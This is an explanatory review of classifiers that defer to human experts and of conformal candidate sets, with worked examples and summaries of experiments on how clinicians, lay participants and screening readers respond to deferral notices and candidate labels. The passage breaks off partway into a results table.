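# Human–AI complementarity with classifiers that defer: how experts use candidate labels and miscoverage rates

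## Classifiers that defer, candidate sets and complementarity

A classifier is a program that assigns each case one label from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis for a photograph of a skin lesion, or "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither" for a social-media post. Most classifiers give every label a probability and return the most probable one. Where mistakes could do serious harm, a person who knows the task usually sees the case as well. Researchers in human–AI complementarity study how to split the work so that the person and the classifier together make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Much of this research concerns classifiers that do something other than name one label.

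A dermatology classifier might give one photograph a probability of .50 of showing a harmless mole, .35 melanoma, .10 a seborrhoeic keratosis (a benign growth) and .05 a basal cell carcinoma. The software could show the doctor the single label "mole". It could instead show a *candidate set* (usually called a prediction set in papers), which lists the labels that remain plausible given the classifier's scores, here "mole or melanoma". Or it could give no answer and pass the photograph to the doctor. This is *deferral*, often called abstention or rejection in the literature, and the message the doctor sees is a *deferral notice*.

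A doctor who sees only the single label doesn't learn that there is a one-in-three chance of melanoma. The candidate set includes melanoma and excludes two other diagnoses, but it doesn't show which of the remaining two is more likely. From a deferral notice alone, the doctor learns only that the case met some rule for deferring, and needs to know the rule to interpret the notice.

### Which cases to defer

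The oldest rule is a threshold on confidence. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and a deferral has a loss of *c*. If the most probable label has probability *p*, answering has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so it is better than deferring exactly when *p* is above 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the value in a worked example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier answers only above .80 and defers the lesion at .50 to the doctor. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities contain estimation errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors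 and rejections, and separate thresholds for the classes can do better.

*Selective prediction* covers any scheme in which a classifier answers some cases and withholds its answer on others. Often nobody can quantify how bad a deferral is. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, describe two alternatives that don't require this number. One is to fix a tolerable error rate and answer as many cases as possible, and the other is to fix the share of cases to answer and make as few errors as possible. Accuracy on the answered cases means little without that share, since a classifier can look near-perfect by answering very few cases. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, also separate two reasons for withholding an answer. A case may be ambiguous, because the classes overlap or the model is too simple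 to tell them apart, or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data. Withholding answers when the top probability falls below a threshold is meant for ambiguous cases. It can miss novel ones altogether, because most ordinary classifiers carry no information about how unusual an input is.

Chow's rejection penalty *c* is also the same whoever receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, treated this as a flaw. Suppose a model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. A threshold would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Their alternative, *learning to defer*, trains the deferral rule to account for how accurate the person is on different cases. The training objective adds the model's losses on the cases it keeps to the person's losses on the cases it passes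 on. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the person has the same loss on every case. They tested the method on criminal-justice and health-insurance records, simulating the people with separate networks that had one extra piece of information. In one test they corrupted the simulated decisions for a subgroup, which made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still outperformed both by deferring more of the cases on which the decision-maker remained reliable.

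Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when only accuracy counts, the ideal rule is to defer if the expert's chance of being right on the case is at least as high as the classifier's top probability. This is Chow's rule with the fixed penalty for deferring replaced by the expert's chance of error. The lesion with a top probability of .50 goes to a doctor who is right on such photographs 70% of the time, but stays with the classifier if the doctor is right only 40% of the time. To train such a system, they treat deferral as one more label by giving the network an extra output, which training pushes up on cases where the expert's recorded answer was correct. The classifier and deferral rule are learned together, which matters when the model is small or data are scarce, because the classifier can fit the other cases better if it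 doesn't also have to fit those the expert handles well.

Later work, reviewed in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), has extended the method to several experts. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) point out that standard methods still treat the information each expert receives as fixed. Their system also chooses which information to send. For a human expert, that information includes whatever the screen shows along with the deferred case.

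### How conformal prediction builds a candidate set

Deferring discards the information in the classifier's prediction. In the dermatology case, the classifier had nearly ruled out basal cell carcinoma, and a candidate set gives the expert that information. A set could include every label with a probability above a round figure such as .20, but a classifier's probabilities may be badly off, and then nobody knows how often the sets omit the true label. *Conformal prediction* chooses the threshold from data. It uses *calibration cases*, which are labelled cases held out from training, to reach a chosen *coverage*, the share of cases whose candidate set contains the true label. The *miscoverage rate*, one minus the coverage, is the share of cases whose set omits the true label. The *class miscoverage rate* is the miscoverage rate among cases whose true label is a given class, such as melanoma.

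*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual version, split conformal prediction, as follows. The numbers are a toy example with nine calibration cases.

1. For each calibration case, compute a score: one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A melanoma to which the classifier gave .80 for melanoma scores .20. High scores mark bad misses. The nine scores, in order, are .05, .10, .20, .30, .40, .55, .60, .70 and .90.
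2. Choose a coverage, here 80%. With *n* calibration cases, multiply *n* + 1 by the coverage and round up. Ten times .80 is 8, so the threshold is the 8th smallest score, .70.
3. For a new case, compute the score that each label would have if it were the true one, and admit every label whose score is at most .70. That means every label with a probability of at least .30.

The lesion has probabilities of .50, .35, .10 and .05, so two labels enter the set, mole and melanoma.

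The 80% follows from ranking the new case's score for its true label, which nobody knows yet, among the nine old scores. If the new case is *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 10. The set contains the true label exactly when that rank is 8 or lower, which has an eight in ten chance. The second step uses *n* + 1 because the new case counts as one of the ten. In general, leaving ties aside, the probability that the set contains the true label is at least the chosen coverage and exceeds it by at most 1/(*n* + 1). Angelopoulos and Bates state the theorem for cases drawn independently from one source, which is a stricter condition than exchangeability. Either condition can fail, for instance when a clinic buys a new camera or starts to see a different mix of patients.

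The chosen coverage changes what the doctor sees. With the same nine calibration scores:

| Chosen coverage | Threshold score | Lowest probability admitted | Candidate set for the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | .40 (5th) | .60 | empty |
| 60% | .55 (6th) | .45 | mole |
| 80% | .70 (8th) | .30 | mole, melanoma |
| 90% | .90 (9th) | .10 | mole, melanoma, keratosis |
| 95% | none (needs a 10th) | 0 | all four labels |

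In the last row, the set includes every label because nine calibration cases are too few to guarantee 95% coverage any other way. The top row shows that a set can be empty, and at 80% coverage this would also happen in any case where no label reached .30. The table also shows how similar candidate sets are to deferral. A set with one label is an ordinary answer, and a set with every label gives the expert no more information than a deferral does. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* that for some classifiers and data, the best conformal sets all contain either one label or every label, so the system amounts to a deferral rule.

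The guarantee holds for any classifier, however poor, but a bad classifier needs large sets to reach the promised coverage. If the scores were pure noise, each set would be a random selection of labels, just large enough to contain the true one at the promised rate. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that the simple score above gives the smallest sets on average but covers hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe an alternative, *adaptive prediction sets*, which adds up the probabilities from the most probable label down to the true one. If the lesion is a melanoma, its score is .50 + .35 = .85. The set for a new case includes labels in the same order until the running total reaches the threshold, so it always contains at least one label.

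The coverage promise is an average over possible calibration samples, while a hospital has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates give the formula for how long-run coverage varies from sample to sample. For the nine-case example, it implies about a one in five chance that the real coverage is below 70%. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, and they recommend a sample of about that size. The promise is also an average over new cases, so it does not guarantee an 80% chance that this particular photograph's set contains the right diagnosis. It doesn't cover the doctor's answer either. A doctor shown "mole or melanoma" can still pick the wrong one, and can also pick a label outside the set if the system allows *free choice* (any label) rather than *restricted choice* (only labels in the set).

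In selective prediction, "coverage" also means the share of cases that the classifier answers. A system with "80% coverage" may therefore be one that defers a fifth of its cases or one whose candidate sets miss the true label in a fifth of cases. The term "deferral rate", meaning the share of cases that the classifier does not answer, avoids this confusion.

### Complementarity and the accounting of a team

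De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, define *complementarity* as a person using the system being more accurate than both the same person alone and the classifier alone. A system can easily meet one of these conditions but not the other. For example, a doctor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 85% with the help of a 90% accurate classifier has improved, but the clinic would make fewer mistakes by following the classifier every time.

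*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a particular task, dataset and way of working together, so a team that has it on one set of photographs may lack it on another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also measures the size of the gain. It reports the proportion of participants who beat the better of the human and the AI working alone, and the average margin over that better performer.

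*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Rastogi and colleagues, who warn against assuming complementarity just because a person and a model work together, and who look for a concrete source, such as access to different information or different objectives. De Toni and colleagues mention the stronger view that complementarity is not worth pursuing unless the expert has information that the classifier lacks. That seems too strong for a classifier with limited training data, which can misread features that the expert also sees. But extra information is the clearest source of complementarity, and Madras and colleagues built it into their simulated decision-makers.

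For deferral, the size of the gain follows from simple accounting. Mozannar and Sontag write the error of the whole system as the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps plus the expert's errors on the cases it defers. The same sum in terms of accuracy needs four quantities: *d*, the deferral rate; *K*, the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps; *C*, the accuracy it would have had on the deferred cases; and *H*, the person's accuracy on the deferred cases. Then

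team accuracy = (1 − *d*) × *K* + *d* × *H*

classifier accuracy = (1 − *d*) × *K* + *d* × *C*

The kept cases contribute equally to both lines and drop out of the difference:

**team accuracy − classifier accuracy = *d* × (*H* − *C*)**

Suppose a classifier defers 20% of its cases. It is right on 97.5% of the cases it keeps and would be right on 60% of those it defers, so its accuracy on all cases would be 90%. A person who gets 70% of the deferred cases right raises the team's accuracy to 92%. The person can help even if they are far less accurate than the classifier across all cases, because they only need to be right on more than 60% of the deferred ones. But the gain is small for the effort, since a ten-point improvement on a fifth of the cases adds only two points overall. Even a person who got every deferred case right would raise the team's accuracy only to 98%, because nobody corrects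 the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps.

If the person does equally well on the deferred cases with or without the classifier, the team's accuracy advantage over the person alone is the share of cases the classifier keeps times its accuracy advantage over the person on those cases. In the example, the team beats the person as long as the person alone would get fewer than 97.5% of the kept cases right. Complementarity under deferral therefore requires the person to be more accurate than the classifier on the deferred cases and less accurate on the kept ones.

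One of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments shows how narrow these leads can be. They used everyday photographs in ten categories, each labelled by about fifty crowd workers (lay people paid online), and simulated an average annotator by sampling from those labels. The annotator alone was right 95.2% of the time. The classifier labelled 52% of the photographs itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and deferred the rest to the annotator, which brought overall accuracy to 96.3%. The annotator must therefore have been right on about 93% of the deferred photographs and 97% of the others. The deferral rule correctly passed the harder half to the annotator, and nearly all of the one-point gain over the annotator alone came from the classifier's two-point lead on the easier half.

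The crowd workers labelled those photographs without being told that a classifier had deferred on any of them, so deferral could not have affected their accuracy. Deferral can affect accuracy in a working system, so *H* in the formula must be the person's accuracy when they see the deferral notice and receive only hard cases. If those conditions lower the accuracy of the person in the worked example from 70% to 58%, the team's accuracy falls to 89.6%, below that of the classifier alone, although neither the classifier nor the deferral rule has changed. In 2025, Ruggieri and Pugnana knew of only one experiment that had tested whether deferral changes how people decide.

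## How people decide when the classifier defers

Researchers usually calculate the accuracy of a deferring system without asking anyone to use it. The argument behind this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Records of past decisions show how accurate people are on each kind of case.
2. People who receive a deferred case decide it as the people in the records did.
3. So a replay of the records gives the team's accuracy. Take the classifier's answer on every case that it keeps, look up the recorded human answer on every case that it defers, and count the mistakes.

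A replay takes very little time or money and can compare thousands of deferral rules on the same cases. Researchers can also check the first premise with more records, for instance by testing a rule on records from people whose decisions weren't used to choose it. Only an experiment can test the second premise, because the people in the records received no deferral notices and worked on both easy and hard cases.

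### A replay in breast cancer screening

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a deferral system that researchers at Google and DeepMind tested by replaying past cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes it as an add-on to a diagnostic model that cannot be modified. For each past case, training requires the model's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's reading of the image, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or other follow-up (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinician are each right at every level of confidence, and defers at the levels where the clinician does better, which are usually in the middle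 of the scale.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. In this retrospective test, CoDoC used the model's result for mammograms on which the model did better and the recorded outcome of double reading for the rest. This produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading every mammogram, without reducing the number of cancers found, and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. When set to favour detection, CoDoC found 71.0% of the cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading.

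Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on past chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, using five commercial models. CoDoC improved three of them. For the two best, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the model's confidence could have helped much. They tried rules with up to ten separate deferral ranges and found almost no gain, even though they gave the rules an unfair advantage by fitting them directly to the test cases. This check is useful before paying radiologists to handle deferred cases, though it also assumes that the radiologists would decide as they did in the records.

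The tests supported the first premise. When CoDoC deferred to mammogram readers whose opinions had not contributed to its training, it outperformed each of them by finding more cancers, producing fewer false positives, or both. The study did not test the second premise, because no clinician received a deferred case. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical", and the paper recommends prospective studies with real readers. Using CoDoC would greatly change readers' working conditions. In the records, about one woman in sixty had cancer. With CoDoC, readers would see only the mammograms that the model could not settle, about a third of the total, and would know why they had received them.

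Three of CoDoC's authors, Dvijotham, Cemgil and Yoram Bachrach, had already worked on an experiment in which a deferral notice changed people's accuracy.

### Camera-trap images and four messages

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiment, which used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such photographs are empty, because heat or wind set off the camera. The classifier is meant to remove the empty ones, and it defers any image whose score falls within one middle range. The researchers chose a range that deferred about 1% of images, which came to 1,297 of the roughly 150,000 test images. The classifier was right on 97.8% of the images it kept, but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred, in which an animal might be far away, camouflaged or half out of the frame.

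The researchers recruited 198 adults in the UK and the US, all lay people, through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants read an introduction to camera-trap images and to the classifier, practised on ten examples, one of which the classifier had got wrong, and then judged 80 images on a scale from "definitely no animal" to "definitely an animal". The classifier had deferred on all 80, but the researchers didn't tell participants that it had deferred on all of them. Each participant saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a deferral notice, 20 with the classifier's prediction and 20 with both, in mixed order. Different participants saw the same image with different messages, so the difficulty of particular images cannot explain the differences in accuracy.

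| Message with the image | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% |
| Prediction | about 56.6% |
| Deferral notice and prediction | about 59% |

The lower two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues give. The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. The notice raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4% when averaged over images with and without a prediction. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% when averaged over images with and without a notice. All three differences are statistically significant.

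Seeing only the classifier's prediction made people less accurate overall. It raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on images that the classifier had labelled correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points on images that the classifier had labelled wrongly, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. Bondi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to people and the classifier tending to fail on the same images. Without a prediction, participants were right on about 66.3% of the images that the classifier had right and only 50.5% of those it had wrong. A correct prediction could therefore improve only the roughly one third of answers that would have been wrong, while a wrong prediction could change the roughly one half that would have been right.

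The 5.1-point gain means that correct predictions changed, on balance, about 15% of the answers that would otherwise have disagreed with them, and the 8.7-point loss means that wrong predictions changed about 17%. Participants were therefore only slightly more willing to follow a wrong prediction than a right one, and the loss was larger mainly because they had more correct answers to lose. They also followed predictions more when they were unsure. Seeing the prediction raised agreement with the classifier by 11.6 points when people had low confidence in their own judgement and by 4.5 points when they had high confidence. A deferral rule tends to select images that leave people unsure, which are also the images where a doubtful prediction influences them most.

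The harm from predictions depends on how the researchers chose the images. They took equal numbers of animals found, animals missed, empty images recognised and empty images mistaken for animals, so the classifier was right on 50% of the 80 images, no better than chance. Among all the deferred images it was right on 57.7%, and if the same gains and losses applied there, the harm would be about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. On the same assumption, showing predictions would help if the classifier were right on more than about 63% of the cases it deferred. Hiding the prediction was therefore right for this classifier and these participants, but the result doesn't support hiding predictions as a general rule.

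It is less clear why the notice helped. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took it as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not measure how long people looked, and they recommend that later studies do so. Alternatively, because images with and without messages were mixed together, some participants may have assumed that an image without a message was easy. In that case, 58.4% understates how well they would have done without any AI, which is the correct baseline for a replay.

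The researchers also gave the survey to two experts who worked with the Serengeti images. Both did better with the deferral notice, although the pattern across the four messages differed from that of the lay participants. Two people are too few to show much about experts, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the specific results would carry over to other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. The benefit to the whole system would be tiny in any case, because with 1% of images deferred, a gain of 3.5 percentage points on those images means about 35 more correct labels in every 100,000.

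### Clinicians and patients with respiratory failure

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the second premise more directly by comparing clinicians who had no AI with clinicians who received deferral notices. The 259 participants came from hospitals in nine US states. About 70% were attending physicians, most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and 95% practised hospital medicine. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

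The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient could have any combination of them or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD, so every patient required three separate decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's medical record to establish the true causes.

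A model scored each of three possible causes from 0 to 100 for 45 patients. Of the resulting 135 predictions, the researchers identified 28 on which the model's accuracy was only about 10%. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. Three of those six had at least one of the 28 inaccurate predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions for their patients. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each inaccurate prediction, but still saw the model's scores for the other causes.

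The results below are for the decisions that involved the 28 bad predictions. A treatment is missed if the patient needed it but the clinician did not choose it, and needless if the clinician chose it but the patient did not need it.

| | No AI | Bad predictions visible | Deferral notice instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among those needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
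| Needless treatments, among those not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, among diseases present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, among diseases absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions cut treatment accuracy by 12 points, and deferral recovered part of that loss. Accuracy was still 7 points lower with deferral than with no AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, so on accuracy alone, the assumption that people decide as they would without AI could still be roughly right. The types of error are evidence against it. With deferral, needless treatments returned to their no-AI level, but missed treatments stayed 11 points above theirs, a significant difference. Clinicians who received the deferral notice missed as many needed treatments as those who saw the model's wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point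 out that for respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating needlessly.

Their registered primary outcome, diagnostic accuracy, recovered almost completely under deferral, from 53% to 62%. This result favours deferral more than the treatment results, which the paper puts first, but the errors shifted in the same direction as in treatment. Compared with no AI, clinicians under deferral had a false diagnosis rate 7 percentage points lower and a missed disease rate 7 points higher. Neither change was statistically significant, so the evidence for a real shift towards missed disease comes mainly from the treatment decisions.

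The deferral group missed more needed treatments only for the causes on which the model had deferred, so the shift doesn't look like a general reluctance to treat. On the 107 mostly correct predictions, which every clinician in the AI stage saw, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw all predictions and 83% in the deferral group. For these predictions, the deferral group missed 11% of needed treatments, compared with 15% without AI. The accuracy of the predictions could have masked some general caution, but only if it was slight.

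A shift of this size could overturn the conclusion of a replay. CoDoC's advantage was 3.4 percentage points in the setting where it found 71.0% of cancers instead of 67.6%. If readers missed 11 points more of the cancers in deferred mammograms than the records imply, that advantage would vanish once the deferred cases included about a third of all cancers. Mammogram readers might react quite differently from hospital clinicians, and a replay does not measure their reaction.

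#### What the notice may have meant to the clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that clinicians may have read the lack of a prediction about heart failure as a sign that the patient did not have it. The researchers had tried to prevent this by not showing participants any deferral until they selected the statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. But someone can pick the right definition and still feel, when reading a patient's chart, that a tool that flagged pneumonia would have flagged heart failure too.

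The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as likelier when they come to mind more easily. A pneumonia score on the screen keeps clinicians thinking about pneumonia, and they give less thought to heart failure, which has no score. If clinicians take a deferral for a negative finding, misses should rise even when the model defers on all three causes. If the visible scores draw attention away, misses should rise most when another cause has a high score. A study could test which explanation is right by varying what appears beside the deferral notice.

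Clinicians also rated the patients as slightly harder under deferral. On a scale from 1 to 4, average difficulty was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions visible and 1.27 with deferral. The deferral notices seem to have alerted clinicians to hard cases without making them more accurate, contrary to the suggestion that such alerts improve accuracy.

#### Which clinicians changed most

In an exploratory analysis, Jabbour and colleagues compared subgroups without significance tests, because the study was too small to support them. Bad predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 18 points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners and by 10 points among physicians. Deferral restored 13 points for the first group but only 2 for physicians. Missed treatments rose by 10 and 11 points in the two groups, so longer training did not appear to protect against that error.

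Previous experience with decision-support software made a larger difference. Under deferral, missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. In the experienced group, treatment accuracy also returned fully to its level without AI. Experience may have taught these clinicians what it means when a tool defers. But they were also older, more often male and more often physicians, and any of these differences, or chance, could account for the result.

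#### Limits of the design

Clinicians always saw the three patients without AI first, so they might have been tired or careless by the later ones. However, their good results when the predictions were accurate make that a weak explanation for the extra misses. Because of a sampling error, some participants saw the same patient twice, first without AI and then with it, but excluding the repeats did not change the findings. The clinicians received a gift card for taking part, and their decisions did not affect any real patient's health.

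How the researchers chose which predictions to withhold matters more for anyone planning to use deferral. They used the true diagnoses to find the bad predictions, which no working system could do. This usefully separates clinicians' reactions to deferral from the quality of a particular deferral rule, but it makes the comparison with visible predictions unusually favourable to deferral. The hidden predictions were right about 10% of the time, whereas the Serengeti classifier would have been right on 57.7% of the images it deferred. A real rule would also hide many correct predictions, and clinicians would lose the benefit of those. The increase in missed treatments relative to no AI doesn't depend on this comparison, because clinicians didn't see the model's wrong answers in either condition.

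### Why the two experiments differ

In the Serengeti experiment, the notice that the classifier had deferred made people more accurate. Among the clinicians, it came with more missed treatments and, if anything, lower accuracy. The most plausible reason is that the clinicians saw predictions for some conditions alongside a notice for another. A camera-trap image involves one yes-or-no question, so the notice gives no information about the answer and there is no other prediction to compare it with. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia, a low one for COPD and a notice for heart failure can easily draw a mistaken conclusion about heart failure by comparing the notice with the scores. Jabbour and colleagues also attribute the difference to the number of answers on the screen, and conclude that findings from single yes-or-no tasks may not transfer. Neither experiment varied that number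 while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

The experiments also differ in their baselines. Bondi and colleagues compared decisions made with a notice to decisions made with no message, when everyone knew the system included an AI. Jabbour and colleagues compared decisions made with a notice to decisions clinicians made before they had heard of the AI. Only the second baseline matches the one used in a replay.

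The participants also differed in how much room they had to improve. Online workers paid a flat £7 for 80 images may well hurry, and a warning that an image is hard could slow them down. Clinicians who had just worked through a patient's history, laboratory results and X-ray perhaps had less extra effort to give.

Finally, the results may conflict less than they appear to. Bondi and colleagues report how the notice affected accuracy but do not separate missed animals from false alarms. Similar accuracy can hide changes in the types of error. Under deferral, the clinicians' accuracy was within a point of its level without AI, but misses and false diagnoses moved 7 points in opposite directions. If the notice made the Serengeti participants more inclined to answer "no animal", readers could not tell from overall accuracy.

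### Effort, later advice and feedback

In a more recent fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. A deferral notice signals that the AI is not confident, so the finding lends some indirect support to the idea that Bondi's participants tried harder when they saw one. The two studies disagree, though, about whether to show people the AI's predictions. The best policy that Agarwal and colleagues found lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and passes the uncertain ones to people along with its prediction. They also found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident about their own information.

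The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that helping people with predictions adds a negligible amount beyond what automating the confident cases achieves. On the Serengeti figures, the effect of showing a prediction changes sign when the classifier is right on about 63% of deferred cases, so two tasks could easily fall on opposite sides of that threshold while the effect is small in both.

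A notice can also change how people treat later advice, which matters for systems like the clinicians' model that defer on only some questions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 online participants to make eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. About half of them saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, while the others received advice every time. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to the option the AI recommended.

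The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skill. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, 53.3% of decisions followed the advice after earlier deferrals, compared with 38.2% in the group that always received advice. Among the rest, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%. That drop was not significant by itself, but the effect differed significantly between people who rated themselves highest and the rest. These "experts" were confident lay people, and their actual accuracy did not predict how they responded. Their willingness to take advice seems to have declined when they always received it, but not when the AI sometimes deferred.

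Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. Self-rated experts reported a lighter mental burden when the AI sometimes deferred (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale), while the other participants reported no change. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15. The AI also deferred at random, although the researchers told participants that it would advise when its input was likely to help. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of occasional deferral, but doesn't show how people react when deferral reliably marks a hard case.

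People might correct some of these reactions if they find out how their decisions turned out. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust*, using confidence scores instead of deferral notices. Their 200 online participants watched a brief animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI picked as most numerous and its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to whether it was right. They saw the result after each of 50 trials.

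When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When it was underconfident, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%. Learning was much harder when high confidence meant the AI was likely to be wrong. Accuracy in that group reached only 69%, and 44% of participants never learned to use the confidence scores properly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. People can learn to correct for overconfidence or underconfidence, but many struggle to give up the belief that higher confidence means the AI is more likely to be right.

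Jabbour and colleagues cite this work as a possible reason why clinicians with experience of decision-support tools did better. The parallel is loose, because Li and Steyvers gave immediate feedback 50 times, while each clinician in the deferral group saw only three patients with a deferred prediction. To learn that "the model defers to you" doesn't mean "no heart failure", a clinician would need to find out how often heart failure was present across many such patients. But Wolczynski and colleagues note that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and they withheld feedback in their experiment for that reason.

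Agarwal and colleagues also point to a way to keep the convenience of a replay without assuming that people behave as before. They used their experiment to estimate how people respond to AI predictions, then calculated how accurate different divisions of labour would be. The calculations accurately predicted the results of arrangements that they had not used in the estimates. A hospital could do something similar with deferral. It could give a sample of its own clinicians real deferral notices, measure their rates of missed and needless treatment separately, and use those rates in the replay instead of the ones from its records.

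## How people use a set of candidate labels

A candidate set can warn a person that a case is hard and also help with the answer, whereas a deferral notice can only give the warning. The set contains the labels that the classifier has not ruled out, and its length indicates how uncertain the classifier is, because conformal prediction usually includes more labels when none stands out. A doctor who sees "mole or melanoma" can look for features that separate those two diagnoses. If nearly every other photograph that morning came with one label, the doctor can also infer that this photograph deserves more time.

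### What the length of a set adds

Suppose the dermatology software always listed the three most probable labels. For the lesion with probabilities of .50, .35, .10 and .05, the list would be mole, melanoma and keratosis. A second lesion, with .96 for mole, .02 for melanoma, .015 for keratosis and .005 for basal cell carcinoma, would get the same list. The doctor would know which diagnoses to consider but couldn't tell from the list which case was doubtful and which was clear. A conformal set that includes every label with a probability of at least .30, as in the 80% example earlier, would contain mole and melanoma for the first lesion and only mole for the second.

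People need some familiarity with the system to interpret the length of a set, because length also depends on the chosen coverage. Three labels may be a short set in one system and a long one in another.

The simplest conformal score also produces some sets of misleading length. With the cut-off at .30, a lesion with probabilities of .34, .22, .22 and .22 gets the one-label set "mole", as does the lesion at .96, although the classifier barely distinguishes the four diagnoses in the first case. Adaptive prediction sets avoid this because a lesion with such even probabilities needs more labels to reach their threshold. The three experiments described next, all with lay people, used *regularised* adaptive prediction sets, a variant that penalises labels far down the ranking to keep the sets short.

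### Sets and fixed lists with the same coverage

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial to find out whether people benefit from the varying length or merely from seeing some alternatives. They recruited 450 lay people through Prolific and required only fluent English. Each person did one of three tasks:

- name a household object photographed from an awkward angle, after seeing the picture for 0.22 seconds (20 possible labels)
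- pick the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 labels)
- say what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a politician or a sports team (20 labels)

Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the classifier's three most probable labels and 50 saw a conformal set. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the top three labels included the true one on the calibration cases, and used that rate as the target coverage for the conformal sets. Both groups that saw candidate labels were shown the coverage on the screen, but not the probabilities or which label the classifier ranked first. All participants could see the full list of labels and choose any of them. They practised on 20 examples, then answered 50 test questions (100 for the photographs), and saw the correct answer after each one. They earned a larger bonus for more correct answers.

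| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's first choice correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
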